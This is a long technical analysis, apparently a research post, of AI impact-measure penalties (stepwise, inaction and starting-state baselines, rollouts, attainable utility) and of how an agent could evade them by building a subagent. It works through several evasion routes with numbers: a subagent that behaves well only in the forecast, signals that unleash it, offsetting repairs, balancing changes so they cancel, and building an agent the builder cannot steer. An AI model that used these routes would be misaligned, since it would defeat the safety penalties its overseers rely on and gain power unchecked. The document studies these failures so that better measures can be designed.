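In the inaction baseline the vase stays whole forever, so A is penalized 1 at step 3 and 1 at every later step. The discounted total is 0.729 + 0.656 + 0.590 + … = 7.29. The rollout penalty is smaller by a factor of 1 − γ, here one tenth, because the rollout averages over the future while the inaction baseline adds a separate penalty for every step. Permanently losing one vase can change the average by at most 1, but the summed penalties can reach 10. Designers could cancel this difference by making the weight β ten times larger.

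Rollouts don't remove the difference in when A is penalized. Under the inaction baseline, A is penalized for as long as the vase is broken, and the penalty stops if the vase turns out to be whole. With rollouts, A is penalized once, based on a prediction. If the prediction is wrong, nothing later corrects it, because A's penalty is zero at every step on which it does nothing. Once SA exists, A has to predict everything SA will do after a noop, which is harder than predicting the conveyor belts in Krakovna's experiments, even though A wrote SA's program.

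Penalizing A in advance for a predicted harm also weakens its reasons to prevent that harm. In *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures*, Krakovna (posting as Vika, 2020) gave the example of a car that has to accelerate to reach its destination. If the agent does nothing after accelerating, the car will run a red light and hit a pedestrian. The agent receives the penalty for the predicted accident when it accelerates, whether or not it later brakes. Once the car is moving, running the light is the default, so going through adds no further penalty, and stopping would probably add another one.

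The post doesn't discuss subagents, but the same reasoning applies to them. Suppose A has received a penalty of 0.729 for SA and switches it off one step before the vase would break. In the stepwise baseline, SA is still running and the vase has one step left, so RV is 0.1, while in the actual state RV is 1. If the penalty covers increases in RV as well as decreases, A receives a further penalty of 0.9 for saving the vase.

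### Summing before or after taking the absolute value

Krakovna and colleagues' formula applies the summary function f after summing over time, so a rise at one step can cancel a fall at another before f is applied.

Take a reservoir whose water level would stay constant if A did nothing, and let V be the level in centimetres. SA holds the water 9 cm too low at k = 2 and 10 cm too high at k = 3, then returns it to normal. The difference in rollout value is

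0.1 × (0.81 × (−9) + 0.729 × 10) = 0.1 × (−7.29 + 7.29) = 0

and the absolute value of 0 is 0. A pays nothing for a drought followed by a flood. SA can hide lasting damage in the same way. If it keeps 2.69 extra tonnes of grain in a store for the first three steps and leaves the store one tonne short forever after, the early surplus has a weight of 0.271 and the later shortage a weight of 0.729. The two products are equal, so the penalty is again zero.

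An agent working alone could seldom arrange this, because the forecast assumes it does nothing after its one action, so the world would have to produce the balancing change by itself. SA can make that change at a planned time. Armstrong observed in *(In)action rollouts* that RV is another measure of value, so A can aim at it directly. To do this, A needs a subagent that brings one weighted sum to the required value for each thing the penalty tracks.

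The same post proposes a stricter formula that applies f at every step and adds up afterwards:

D(s; s′) = Σ w Σ γᵏ·f(V(sₖ) − V(s′ₖ))

For the reservoir, with f as the absolute value, this gives 7.29 + 7.29 = 14.58. The formula leaves out the factor 1 − γ, which would reduce the penalty to 1.458, but either way the flood no longer offsets the drought. SA now has to match the baseline at every step. For the vase, the stricter formula gives 7.29, the same as the discounted total under the inaction baseline. Armstrong remarked that the stricter penalty resembles an inaction penalty that begins just before the latest action.

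Krakovna and colleagues' simpler measure, based on how hard it is to get back to the baseline, already compares the two forecasts step by step. Its terms can't be negative, so they can't cancel. Krakovna and colleagues don't say why their general formula uses the other order, but it saves work because RV needs one number for each state, while the stricter formula needs one for each pair of states. With 1,000 states, the stricter formula needs up to a million numbers for each feature.

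### Whether the penalty at creation is large enough

Krakovna's argument relies on the forecast including SA's conduct. On this view, the penalty missed SA in the teleporter world only because, in that example, the auxiliary reward counted just A's own arrival at the red button and SA never went there. If the reward had counted any robot's arrival and SA had gone to the button, the forecast would have included the press and A would have been penalized. A could then avoid the penalty only by building subagents that achieve none of the auxiliary rewards. Krakovna argued that designers could rule this out by choosing rewards that every subagent achieves, such as a reward for reaching any state except the one before SA existed.

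Armstrong objected that such a reward requires a general way to identify subagents. Krakovna replied that it requires only recognising one state, such as the starting state, and that nobody has to classify the other states by whether they contain a subagent.

That answer resolves the objection about definitions, but the proposed reward doesn't distinguish small changes from large ones. In a world where nothing moves by itself, nudging a chair takes the world out of its starting state just as permanently as building SA does. If the penalty counts the steps spent away from that state, A receives the same penalty for either action, so the reward gives it no reason to prefer moving the chair. If a candle is burning in the room, both forecasts leave the starting state at once, and the penalty disappears.

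This is why Armstrong's point about relative penalties matters more, and the reservoir example shows how much a subagent could lower its own penalty through fine control. Krakovna maintained that the penalty for building SA would still reflect whatever impact SA had in the forecast.

Both of them agreed that building SA makes the stepwise baseline work almost like an inaction baseline. Since A will do nothing after building SA, the forecast from the actual state is what will happen. The forecast from the stepwise baseline is what would have happened if A had done nothing instead of building SA, and nothing afterwards. A's penalty therefore depends on the gap between the real future and a future of inaction. The inaction baseline makes the same comparison, but starts from when A was first switched on rather than from SA's creation. A still has a little more freedom than under a true inaction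 baseline, because whatever it changed before building SA is part of both futures.

A commenter on *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* objected that the stepwise baseline with rollouts equals the inaction baseline only on the first step, because the imagined world branches off from a later point each time. Armstrong answered that the later branches make no difference here. A takes only noops after creating the subagent, so every later comparison is between two identical states.

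### The winding road

Moving to an inaction baseline helps A only if the two baselines give different penalties for ordinary work, and they can differ greatly when doing nothing is dangerous. Krakovna and colleagues gave the example of an agent driving along a winding road. A driver who stops steering at any moment will crash, so the forecast after a noop includes a crash. If the agent spills coffee in the car, the spill isn't penalized, because the crash would have spilled the coffee too. Full rollouts do penalize the spill, but only partly. If the predicted crash is three steps away, the penalty is 0.27 instead of 1, and the closer the crash, the smaller the penalty.

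The example also works in the opposite direction, which is the one that matters for subagents. Krakovna pointed out to Armstrong that rollouts can repeatedly penalize the agent for turning the wheel, which the inaction baseline wouldn't do, and that this could make changing the baseline worthwhile for A.

A car parked at the start of a long road with a bend every five steps shows how large the effect could be. V is 1 while the car is whole, γ is 0.9, and the penalty covers both rises and falls. If A sets off and then does nothing, the car crashes at the first bend, so the penalty for setting off is γ⁵ = 0.59. At the bend, A turns the wheel. In the stepwise baseline, the car has just crashed and RV is 0. In the forecast from the actual state, the car stays whole for five steps and crashes at the next bend, so RV is 0.41. A therefore receives a penalty of 0.41 at this bend and at every later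 one. Discounted to the start, the penalties for setting off and for all the turns add up to 1.18.

Smashing the parked car with a hammer would have cost 1.

Now suppose A builds SA in the driver's seat and does nothing itself. The forecast contains a driver who steers through every bend, so the car is undamaged at every step with or without SA, and the penalty is 0. This is correct for the car, since a careful drive does no damage. Letting SA drive also restores the penalty for the coffee, because the forecast with SA contains no crash to hide the stain.

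The danger arises because A's penalty for driving carefully itself is 1.18. Suppose that SA takes a short cut and breaks a vase three steps into the journey. If the vase counts as much as the car, A's penalty for building this SA is 0.729, so A still does better than by driving safely itself. The penalty for building a careful SA would be lower still, so A has no reason to prefer a careless one in itself. But if the short cut brings the task reward forward by enough, or if a careful driver is much harder to build, A will accept the broken vase. The rollout does penalize A for SA's damage, as Krakovna said it would, but the penalty is still lower than that of the safe plan, as Armstrong said it might be.

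Inaction causes trouble in other settings too. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) pointed out in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* that doing nothing on a motorway probably means a crash within seconds. They also considered an agent that jumps. If the forecast allows only noops after the jump, the agent can't plan its landing, and the penalty treats the jump as a fall. They suggested that future rollouts should follow some other policy (a rule for choosing actions), such as the agent's current one. In a comment on Vika's post, Turner proposed training a "dumber" policy to stand in for inaction, so that the baseline would reflect what normally ought to happen.

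If the forecast assumes that A keeps steering, it contains no crash at the next bend. Either idea could therefore greatly reduce the penalty for driving, provided that one missed step isn't already fatal. But the two ideas have different consequences for subagents, because a substitute policy may be quite unlike what A does after it has built SA.

### A subagent that behaves well only in the forecast

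Armstrong also claimed that SA could do no harm in the predicted world and do as it liked in the real one. SA preserves A's ability to earn the auxiliary reward while A follows the rollout policy π₀, and acts freely as soon as A does anything else. This works only if A's behavior reveals which world SA is in, so it depends on how π₀ relates to what A actually does.

Suppose first that the designers keep the noop for the one-step baseline but replace inaction in the rollouts with a safer-looking routine, in which A walks back to its charging dock. A programs SA to leave the vase alone while A is walking to the dock and to break it otherwise. In the forecast from the creation step, A walks to the dock and SA leaves the vase alone, so the penalty falls from 0.729 to 0. In reality, A stands still and SA breaks the vase. Each noop makes the actual state identical to the stepwise baseline, so A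 receives no penalty in the later steps either.

The only remaining restriction is that SA must not have done damage by the end of the step in which it is created, because the forecast begins with the actual state, before any imagined walking. In Krakovna and colleagues' average, the actual state has a weight of 1 − γ, or 0.1.

This exploit works only because the baseline uses the noop while the rollouts use the walk to the dock. Armstrong told a commenter that it shows why designers should use the same policy for both. If the walk also replaced the noop in the one-step baseline, A would have to keep walking to the dock to keep its penalty at zero, and SA would have to go on behaving. A substitute policy for the winding road is therefore safe only if it is used in both the baseline and the rollouts.

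When the rollouts assume noops and A actually takes noops, SA can't tell the forecast from what actually happens. Its program produces the same behaviour in both, so the 0.729 doesn't change. The same is true of rollouts that follow A's current policy, as Lindner and colleagues suggested, because A's policy after creating SA is to do nothing. In *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*, a reader asked how the trick could work if π₀ was inaction, and Armstrong conceded that it couldn't. Krakovna's and Turner's groups both roll out noops from a noop baseline, so their designs are safe from this particular trick.

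In *(In)action rollouts*, Armstrong had earlier suggested a way round the difficulty. A makes itself known to SA through an action that is almost a noop, such as sending SA an extra message and changing nothing else. The rollouts contain only true noops, so if SA receives the message, it can tell that it isn't in a rollout. Armstrong expected the message to incur a tiny penalty and leave SA almost unrestricted afterwards.

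In an early version of the longer post, A signalled by spinning on the spot. A commenter asked whether A would be penalized for spinning. If A spins and then waits, SA runs all over the place, but if A only waits, nothing happens. Armstrong agreed and rewrote the passage, thanking a reader called Gurkenglas for finding the flaw. The posts don't give the size of the penalty for signalling, but it can be calculated from the formulas.

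When the penalty measures a feature of the world, A incurs it in full. Suppose SA will break the vase three steps after A signals, and will behave perfectly if no signal comes. Building SA incurs no penalty, since the forecast contains no signal. One step later, A sends the signal. In the forecast from the actual state, the vase breaks after three steps, which gives an RV of 0.271. The stepwise baseline contains the same SA without the signal, and its RV is 1. The penalty for the signal is therefore 0.729, however faint the signal is, because the rollout measures an action's consequences and not its size. A has only delayed both the penalty and the breakage by one step.

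A can't avoid the penalty by splitting the signal into many small ones either. If SA breaks the vase only after the tenth message, the first nine incur no penalty, but the tenth does, because it changes the forecast from a whole vase to a broken one. With any other threshold, the message that reaches it changes the forecast in the same way.

With an indexical measure, a signal can go without a penalty. V now depends on what A could attain if it stopped standing still and pursued the auxiliary reward. In the button gridworld, V is γ⁸ = 0.43 while A stays at its starting point. After the signal, SA walks past the red button on its way to the blue one. At each step of the forecast, the penalty depends on how soon A could get the red button pressed from there. SA is programmed to keep out of the way if A starts to move, and not to press the button itself, so A would still need its eight moves.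 V is therefore 0.43 in both forecasts at every step, and the signal incurs no penalty.

SA could have taken the same walk without any signal, though. A's movement shows that A is pursuing the auxiliary reward, and SA can respond to that directly. A can signal without penalty only under the same conditions that let it build SA without penalty. If SA plans to press the red button three steps after the signal, A could collect the reward just by waiting. V then rises to 0.73 as soon as A sends the signal, and the stricter formula penalises the rise. A is also penalised over a vase it has an auxiliary reward for keeping whole, unless SA could repair the vase on request. So in the standard design, where the baseline and the rollouts both use noops, signalling adds nothing to what A could do already.

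A practical difficulty remains. A commenter on *(In)action rollouts* doubted that SA could keep V at its baseline value for every auxiliary reward and every forecast length unless it did nothing. Armstrong replied that this depends on how early SA can tell which reward A is pursuing. If SA can tell at once, it has to manage only that reward, but if it has to wait, it must keep enough power in reserve to adjust many different rewards, which gives A a reason to build a subagent that gains control of them quickly.

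Another reader thought this was circular, because A's best route to the reward depends on what SA does, and SA's behaviour depends on whether A is taking its best route. Armstrong replied that A wrote SA's program and can plan around it, and that in simple cases a rule such as getting out of the way when A moves is enough. That rule is easy to write for one red button, but nobody in the exchange produced a program that would work for thirty random auxiliary rewards, the number Turner and colleagues used by default.

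## The case for a fixed comparison: starting state and inaction

Once A has built SA, every noop resets the stepwise baseline to a world that already contains SA. A can't reset the inaction baseline this way, because sₜ⁽⁰⁾ depends only on how the world started and how it develops when A does nothing. The starting state, s₀, doesn't change. With the inaction or starting-state baseline, A can't escape the penalty for SA's work just by doing nothing. How much protection this gives depends on what the deviation measure tracks.

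### Features of the world

Suppose again that SA knocks down a wall between t = 40 and t = 41 while A does nothing. In the inaction world nobody built SA, so the wall is still standing. If the penalty is 1 point for every step with the wall down, A has incurred 60 points by t = 100, compared with none under the stepwise baseline without rollouts.

With a feature measure such as twenty billion questions, this works for any subagent, whatever its design:

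D(sₜ) = Σ w·|V(sₜ) − V(sₜ⁽⁰⁾)|

Each V is a feature of the world, such as the height of the wall, and no term in the sum refers to A. The penalty is therefore the same whether A or SA knocks down the wall, and whether or not SA was following orders. Armstrong concluded that a subagent makes no difference with this combination of baseline and measure. Naiff and Goel point out that an agent could persuade a human to act for it instead of building a subagent, but a wall that the human knocks down adds just as much to the sum.

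Counting everybody's actions has a drawback that Turner described before the subagent debate began. If an impact measure penalizes an agent for what others do in response to it, the agent has a reason to restrain them. But exempting what others do gives the agent a reason to act through them. An inaction baseline with a feature measure penalizes the agent for other people's responses, so a delivery robot would keep being penalized for the bicycles that residents moved out of its way. SA's actions count for the same reason.

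The fixed baseline also gives A a lasting reason to keep SA under control. With stepwise rollouts, A incurred a further penalty of 0.9 if it switched SA off one step before SA broke a vase. With the inaction baseline, saving the vase adds no penalty, while letting it break adds 1 at every later step, or 9 in total after discounting at γ = 0.9. The penalty also depends on what SA actually does, so if SA malfunctions and breaks something A never expected it to touch, A is penalized for as long as the damage lasts.

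Armstrong and Levinstein acknowledged that an extremely powerful AI, with or without a subagent, could take control of the world and set the measured features to any values it liked. The features therefore have to register a takeover while it is still under way. A powerful SA could likewise hold the features at their baseline values while changing everything else. Naiff and Goel still expect growing power to weaken twenty billion questions less than measures based on reachability.

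### Twenty-eight turns or nine

An indexical measure gives less protection. In the button gridworld, V depends on how soon A could get the red button pressed, and the baseline value of V stays at 0.43. If the penalty covers only gains, A incurs a penalty of max(0, V(sₜ) − V(sₜ⁽⁰⁾)) at each step.

The short corridor to the blue button leads past the red one. Suppose each of A's first seven moves brings it one square closer to the red button. V then rises from 0.43 to 0.48, then 0.53, and so on up to 0.90, and at each step A is penalized by the difference between V and 0.43. Discounted to the start, these penalties add up to 0.99 before the designers apply a weight. The nine-turn trip would earn only γ⁹, or 0.39, so A does better to stay where it is. The winding corridor adds no penalty, but the trip takes 28 turns, which reduces the reward to γ²⁸, about 0.05.

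Suppose A spends five turns building SA. SA waits two turns and then walks down the short corridor in nine. The reward arrives after 16 turns and is worth 0.19, more than three times what A could earn by walking. The penalty is zero throughout. When SA is beside the red button, it could press it in one move, so a measure of SA's own access would give 0.90. But V measures A's access, and A is still eight moves away.

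The baseline works as intended here because it never contains SA. The failure is in the other term of the subtraction, V(sₜ), which doesn't rise when SA gains access to the button.

SA is even more useful if the designers remove the one-way door beside the blue button, because A then incurs a penalty whichever way it walks. If the penalty is weighted heavily enough, A working alone would never go to the blue button. With SA, it can still complete the task without a penalty.

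Armstrong saw no general way to define SA's access, which makes it hard to repair the penalty by adding that access to it. SA might be a brainless machine that can only go straight ahead, or even a boulder that A has set rolling. Momentum takes the boulder past the red button, and it makes little sense to ask what would happen if the boulder decided to turn south. Armstrong could find no principled difference between a boulder kept away from the button by the laws of physics and a robot kept away by its program.

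### Why A has to give up control

SA escapes the penalty only if A can't direct it. Suppose SA obeys spoken orders and is now beside the red button. A could call out "go south", and SA would press the button one turn later. V is therefore 0.90, and A incurs a penalty of 0.47 even if it never gives the order. An obedient SA would have to take the winding corridor, just as A would. Naiff and Goel state that the exploit works only if the builder doesn't control the subagent once it begins to act, because otherwise the subagent's actions are part of the builder's own.

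SA's program must also be hard to change. If A could reprogram an almost finished SA and send it to the red button, that possibility might raise V. In Armstrong's design, A therefore writes the program as early as it can and hardwires it.

A could still keep an off-switch for SA without changing V from 0.43, because stopping SA wouldn't bring the red button any closer. But the penalty gives A no reason to add one, and it penalizes A for being able to steer SA towards the button. So a measure meant to prevent A from becoming too powerful gives it a reason to create a capable agent that it can't steer.

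### Passing the red button without pressing it

SA is still somewhat restricted. Suppose the designers move the red button into the short corridor, so every robot has to step on it to get through. If A's program sends SA that way, A can collect the auxiliary reward by waiting. V is γ⁷ when SA is seven moves from the button, and it rises to 1 as SA arrives. The penalties, discounted to the start of those seven moves, total 1.37, far more than the blue button is worth.

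A would therefore send SA along the winding corridor. Even if the one-way door is gone, this still helps, because SA can come close to the red button on the last stretch without a penalty and A can't.

Armstrong then changed the auxiliary reward to show how narrow the restriction is. A robot now collects the reward only if it stays on the red button for an odd number of turns. SA can therefore walk onto the button, wait there for one extra turn and walk off. It reaches the blue button after ten turns, for a reward of 0.35, not counting the building time, and A incurs no penalty. A couldn't take the same walk without a penalty, because V measures the most that A could collect, and a robot approaching the button could always choose to stay for an odd number of turns.

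In the teleporter world, the same reasoning prevents SA from stepping on the red button but lets it acquire the power to teleport, which the penalty was meant to prevent.

### What the penalty guarantees about the pair

Armstrong proved that these examples follow a general rule. Let v(s, π, ρ) be the auxiliary reward to expect from state s if A follows policy π and SA follows policy ρ. A wrote SA's program, so SA's policy is a response to A's, written σ(π). Let α be the policy that A actually follows, and let B be the value in the inaction baseline, which neither robot can change. Then define:

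- the actual prospect, v_act = v(s, α, σ(α));
- A's ability, V_A = max over π of v(s, π, σ(π));
- the pair's ability, V_pair = max over π and ρ of v(s, π, ρ).

A's actual policy is one of those it could choose, so v_act can't exceed V_A. The pair can do whatever A can do with SA's program as it stands, and can also change what SA does, so V_A can't exceed V_pair:

v_act ≤ V_A ≤ V_pair

A penalty on lost ability uses f(x) = max(0, −x), which never increases as x increases. It follows that

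f(V_pair − B) ≤ f(V_A − B)

The designers would like to penalize the pair, but they can't calculate that penalty. It is no larger than the penalty they apply to A. If A hasn't lost any ability, the pair hasn't either.

A penalty on gained ability uses f(x) = max(0, x), which never decreases as x increases. The inequality for the pair now points the other way, and the pair may have gained far more than the penalty on A reflects. What remains is

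f(v_act − B) ≤ f(V_A − B)

A small penalty on A therefore limits how much auxiliary reward the two robots actually bring about, but it doesn't limit how much they *could* bring about. The values when SA is beside the red button and about to walk past show the difference:

| Quantity | Value | Gain over the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Auxiliary reward that the robots will actually collect | 0 | None |
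| Auxiliary reward that A could collect | 0.43 | None |
| Auxiliary reward that the pair could collect | 0.90 | 0.47 |

Attainable utility normally penalizes change in either direction. Since |x| is the sum of the two functions, the pair is held to the strict limit on losing ability and only to the weak limit on gaining it. Armstrong thought the reverse would have been better, because low impact is mainly meant to prevent excessive power.

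Armstrong's summary is that a subagent roughly turns attainable utility into twenty billion questions, because a rule against being able to do something becomes a rule against doing it. Attainable utility is weaker than this comparison suggests. Armstrong and Levinstein wanted features that any great gain in power would disturb, whereas randomly drawn auxiliary rewards aren't chosen for that purpose. Armstrong expected that the subagent could become very powerful before any of these rewards rose noticeably, and could then take full control of them.

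### What preserving ability is worth

The guarantee about lost ability can make an independent SA useless to A. In another version of the gridworld, A starts 15 moves from the red button and the loose parts include no legs. To make SA mobile, A would have to give up its own legs. It could then no longer reach the red button, so V would fall from γ¹⁵, about 0.21, to zero, and A would incur a penalty of 0.21.

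If A can order an obedient SA onto the red button soon enough, A keeps its ability to get the button pressed, even without legs. A can then order SA to walk past the red button to the blue one. A therefore benefits from controlling SA when the penalty covers losses, and from SA's independence when it covers gains. If the penalty covers both, A needs a subagent that obeys it up to a point and keeps V at the baseline value.

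Armstrong judged that subagents leave the relative reachability penalty intact and mostly neutralize the attainable utility penalty, but even an intact penalty may not prevent much harm. Naiff and Goel argue that a powerful enough agent can have a large impact and still keep its goals within reach. For example, an obedient SA might break vases while working but be able to rebuild any of them quickly on request. A could then still reach the states with intact vases, so the penalty would cover only the short delay. The vases would stay broken unless A had some reason to order SA to rebuild them.

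### The starting state and a world held still

Where nothing changes by itself, the starting state and the inaction baseline are the same, so the arguments about SA apply equally to both. Krakovna and colleagues tested one such world, in which the agent has to push a box out of its way. Relative reachability and attainable utility led the agent to choose the safe push with either baseline.

In a changing world, the starting state is a practical baseline because designers can record it without predicting anything. But in the Sushi experiment, using it as the baseline led an agent to take a diner's dish off the belt. That agent worked alone, so any claim about what a subagent would add is inferred from the formula.

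Suppose ten diners will each eat a dish at step 20. The penalty adds 1 point per step for every dish that is eaten in either the actual world or the baseline but not both. Under the starting-state baseline with γ = 0.9, a dish eaten at step 20 adds γ²⁰/(1 − γ), or about 1.2 points, and ten dishes add about 12. If A builds an SA that clears the belt before the diners can eat, it avoids all 12 points. Under the inaction baseline, the same SA would add 12 points, because the diners eat in the inaction world.

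An agent working alone has to weigh interference against progress, because it can't work on its task while it guards the dishes. A subagent removes this conflict, since SA can guard the dishes full time while A works. If more things are changing than one subagent can guard, A has a reason to build several. SA can lower the penalty without concealing anything, by keeping the measured parts of the world as they were, and this puts it in conflict with people who want to change those parts.

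The guarantee about lost ability makes this worse because it ensures that the pair keeps A's initial abilities. If A could reach a state with uneaten sushi at the start, the pair must stop the diner from eating the sushi to keep that ability.

### When the penalty has reached its maximum

A fixed baseline can also fail because the deviation measure has a maximum. Krakovna and colleagues' simplest measure, unreachability, is

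d(s; s′) = 1 − R(s; s′)

where R is reachability. The penalty is 1, its maximum, whenever there is no way back. In the Sushi world it was stuck there and had no effect on the agent's behavior.

The same arithmetic would apply to SA. Suppose the penalty is already at its maximum and has a weight of β = 3. A can build a careful SA that earns a task reward of 10 or a careless one that earns 12. Either way, A loses 3 points at every step, which sums to 30 after discounting, so the totals are −20 for the careful SA and −18 for the careless one. A prefers the careless SA, and raising β doesn't change this because it lowers both totals equally.

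The inaction baseline doesn't prevent saturation, because a single irreversible step makes the inaction world unreachable. In the box world, even the safe push was irreversible, because after pushing the box back, the agent would be on the wrong side of it and could never restore the exact starting state. The safe and unsafe pushes therefore both received a penalty of 1, and unreachability failed under every baseline that Krakovna and colleagues tested.

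Building SA might itself be irreversible. If A can't dismantle SA and put the pieces back where they were, the penalty reaches its maximum when A finishes building. After that, nothing SA does can increase A's penalty for any later step.

Relative reachability also has a maximum, because A can't lose more options than it had, but the measure approaches that maximum only after A has lost most of those options. Feature measures may have no maximum, since a sum of differences in water levels or prices can keep growing as long as the levels or prices can.

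Armstrong and Levinstein meant their penalty to have no upper limit, but their main formula gives it one, because it takes the largest gap between two probabilities, which can't exceed 1. The limit is harmless if μ is larger than any reward the task could give and A still has some plan with a low penalty, because doing nothing is then better than any plan that reaches the maximum.

A more serious weakness is that the formula can give almost no penalty for a change that SA is certain to make. Suppose 30 of the features are coin tosses that A can't predict, and SA will certainly change one more feature. Each cell covers all the answers at once, so each possible cell has a probability of 1 in 2³⁰, with the AI on or off. The largest gap is therefore less than one in a billion, and the penalty is close to zero. Armstrong and Levinstein allowed that softer versions of the formula might work as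 well. Armstrong's later version compares the expected value of each feature separately, so it counts the change in full. Features protect against subagents only if they are compared in some such way.

### Predicting a world that never happened

Nobody can observe the inaction world, so A has to estimate it. Krakovna and colleagues' agents had a perfect model for this, but Naiff and Goel point out that an agent outside a gridworld would use its own imperfect model of the world to calculate both the baseline and the deviation. It would then have a reason to alter the model until the penalty looked small, so A may be able to influence the estimate even though it can't influence the inaction world.

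The designers could make a forecast before they switch A on and then lock it. But if a storm breaks a window at t = 50, the locked forecast will still contain an intact window. A will incur a penalty for the broken window and have a reason to build an SA that guards windows, much as it would with the starting-state baseline. If the designers let A update the forecast, they must rely on A to separate the storm's effects from SA's.

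Errors also grow with the length of the episode. A model that predicts one step at a time has to use each prediction as the input to the next. *Beyond Myopic World Models* (2026) gives a limit on the resulting error after K steps:

ε(1 + L + L² + … + Lᴷ⁻¹)

Here ε is the largest error in a single step, and L is the largest factor by which one step can multiply the difference between two states. With ε = 0.001 and L = 1.1, the accumulated error is at most 0.016 after 10 steps and about 138 after 100. A model can avoid this accumulation by predicting the distant state directly, but the direct prediction becomes harder to learn as K grows.

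*A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) describes remedies that regularly correct long forecasts against observed evidence. The stepwise baseline does this automatically because it starts from the last actual state. No such evidence exists for the inaction world after A first acts. Training a model on the outcomes of alternative actions doesn't remove the difficulty. *Learning Counterfactual World Models for Embodied Reasoning under Partial Observability* (2026) proposes such a method but lists long-horizon compounding error among its unsolved problems. Designers can't solve this by shortening the forecast, because an SA can wait until the forecast period has passed. As *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) notes, a short forecast may be useful without establishing that a long-term safety condition holds.

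Even a perfect predictor may be unable to work out the inaction baseline, which is what would have happened under the same hidden conditions if A had done nothing. Those conditions include the weather and the moods of passers-by. *Counterfactual World Models* (2026) considers a boat that picks a heading while an unseen current pushes it. A model trained on past trips can learn where each heading leads on average. The paper proves that such data alone, however much there is, can't show where *this* boat would have ended up on another heading in the same current.

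The paper's remedy is to add the predicted difference between the two actions to the observed outcome. In four simulated settings, this raised the share of variation in the true alternative outcome explained by the model from 38–46% to 86–96%. The guarantee covers short transitions in which the action and the disturbance act as separate forces, and it can fail when objects collide. That suits a stepwise baseline, which replaces one action with a noop. It suits an inaction baseline less well, because that baseline replaces every action since the start, and SA may have been colliding with things for hours.

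Using an average over inaction outcomes instead of the true one brings back a problem that the inaction baseline was supposed to solve. Suppose hidden gusts of wind break a vase early in one episode out of ten, whatever A does. An averaged baseline gives the vase a value of 0.9, so A's penalty at every later step is 0.9 if the vase breaks and 0.1 if it survives. On average, A is penalized 0.18 per step for outcomes it didn't affect. If A builds an SA to shield the vase from the wind, the vase always survives and the penalty falls to 0.10. With the true inaction baseline, the penalty would be zero for leaving the vase alone and 0.10 on average for shielding it.

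Armstrong and Levinstein's comparison avoids this because it uses two forecasts, and the gusts are equally likely in both. But the penalty then depends on what A expects SA to do rather than on what SA does. Armstrong and Levinstein saw ignoring effects that the AI can't predict as a benefit. If an AI serves a capricious voter apricots for breakfast and this happens to tip a close election, the AI shouldn't incur a large penalty for the result. But the same rule can favor an AI that builds a subagent without looking closely at what it will do.

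## Undoing measured changes: offsetting by a subagent

A subagent that has done damage can lower its builder's penalty by reversing the part of the damage that the penalty measures. An agent working alone did something similar in the Vase experiment, when it collected its reward under the inaction baseline and then put the vase back on the belt. The stepwise baseline removes an agent's incentive to offset its own actions, but not its incentive to build a subagent that does the offsetting.

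### A vase broken at step 3 and replaced at step 5

Suppose A's task is to fetch a ring from inside an heirloom vase. A builds SA and then does nothing. SA could fish the ring out with a hook, but that takes longer, so it breaks the vase at step 3, takes the ring, and puts a new vase of the same pattern on the table at step 5. The penalty tracks a single feature, V, which is 1 while an unbroken vase of that pattern is on the table and 0 otherwise. The owner has lost the heirloom, but V differs from the baseline only at steps 3 and 4.

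With γ = 0.9, the discounted penalty under the inaction baseline is 0.729 + 0.656, or about 1.39. It would have been 7.29 if SA had left the pieces on the floor. The stepwise baseline with rollouts averages over the future instead of summing, which divides both figures by ten. A therefore incurs a penalty of 0.139 for building this SA, compared with 0.729 for building one that leaves the pieces. Under either baseline, the new vase removes 81% of the penalty. Without rollouts, the stepwise penalty is zero whether or not SA replaces the vase, so A has no reason to make SA carry a spare.

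Under the stepwise baseline, however, A does worse by replacing the vase itself than by leaving it broken. Breaking the vase at step 3 incurs a penalty of 1. By step 5 the baseline contains a broken vase, so replacing it is a new change, and a penalty that covers rises as well as falls adds another 1. Discounted to the start, the two penalties total 0.729 + 0.590 = 1.32, whereas leaving the vase broken incurs only the first.

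| Baseline | Who breaks the vase | Left broken | Replaced at step 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inaction | A or SA | 7.29 | 1.39 |
| Stepwise with rollouts | A | 0.73 | 1.32 |
| Stepwise with rollouts | SA | 0.73 | 0.14 |
| Stepwise without rollouts | SA | 0 | 0 |

If the penalty covers only falls, A's own replacement neither raises nor lowers it. SA's replacement lowers the penalty in both cases, because the forecast at SA's creation already includes everything SA's program will make it do, including the repair. The stepwise baseline with rollouts therefore gives A no reason to repair what it breaks and a strong reason to write repairs into SA's program. This follows from the formula, not from an experiment.

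Repairing damage sooner also lowers the penalty. Under rollouts, damage that begins at step k and lasts n steps incurs a penalty of γᵏ(1 − γⁿ). An SA that replaced the vase after one step instead of two would reduce the penalty from 0.139 to 0.073.

If the shop has no more vases of that pattern when SA arrives, the inaction baseline keeps adding 1 point per step until SA finds one elsewhere. The rollout penalty stays the same because it was fixed when A built SA.

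As long as nobody else touches the vase, the starting-state baseline gives the same figures as the inaction baseline. But the starting-state baseline also rewards SA for reversing other people's actions. If the owner gives the vase away at step 5 and SA fetches it back at step 7, A's discounted penalty falls by 4.78 under the starting-state baseline. Under the inaction baseline it rises by 4.78, because the owner would have given the vase away even without A.

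Some penalties are still more generous to repairs. *All’s Well That Ends Well*, by Charlie Griffin and colleagues (2022), proves that the total size of its "distance-impact" penalty depends only on the agent's final impact on the environment. As Naiff and Goel write the formula, each step adds

γ·d(next state) − d(current state)

where d is the distance between the measured features and their baseline values. A growing distance adds to the penalty, and a shrinking one earns a refund. For the replaced vase, the discounted entries are 0.729, −0.073 and −0.656, which add up to zero. In gridworlds this penalty prevented side effects and still let agents finish their tasks. But an SA could do anything at all to the measured features along the way, provided that they matched the baseline at the last step.

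### Balancing an ability instead of a vase

Armstrong's examples concern what A could do, so SA has to offset changes in A's prospects. In one example, the reward is for staying on the red button for an odd number of turns, and SA's second turn undoes the first before it can count.

This depends on SA being unable to do anything else. If A could call SA off the button after one turn, V would then be at least 0.9, compared with a baseline of 0.43. A can get credit for the second turn only by building that turn into a machine that A can't redirect. A feature measure would also miss the crossing if its only feature were whether anyone had collected the reward.

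The other example uses a penalty on both gains and losses of ability. A is eight moves from the red button and gives SA the only set of legs. From then on, A can get the button pressed only by ordering SA to press it. If SA moves more than eight squares from the button, A has lost ability, and if SA could get there in fewer than eight turns, A has gained some. In Armstrong's solution, SA stays within eight squares of the button but always takes exactly eight turns to reach it when A gives the order.

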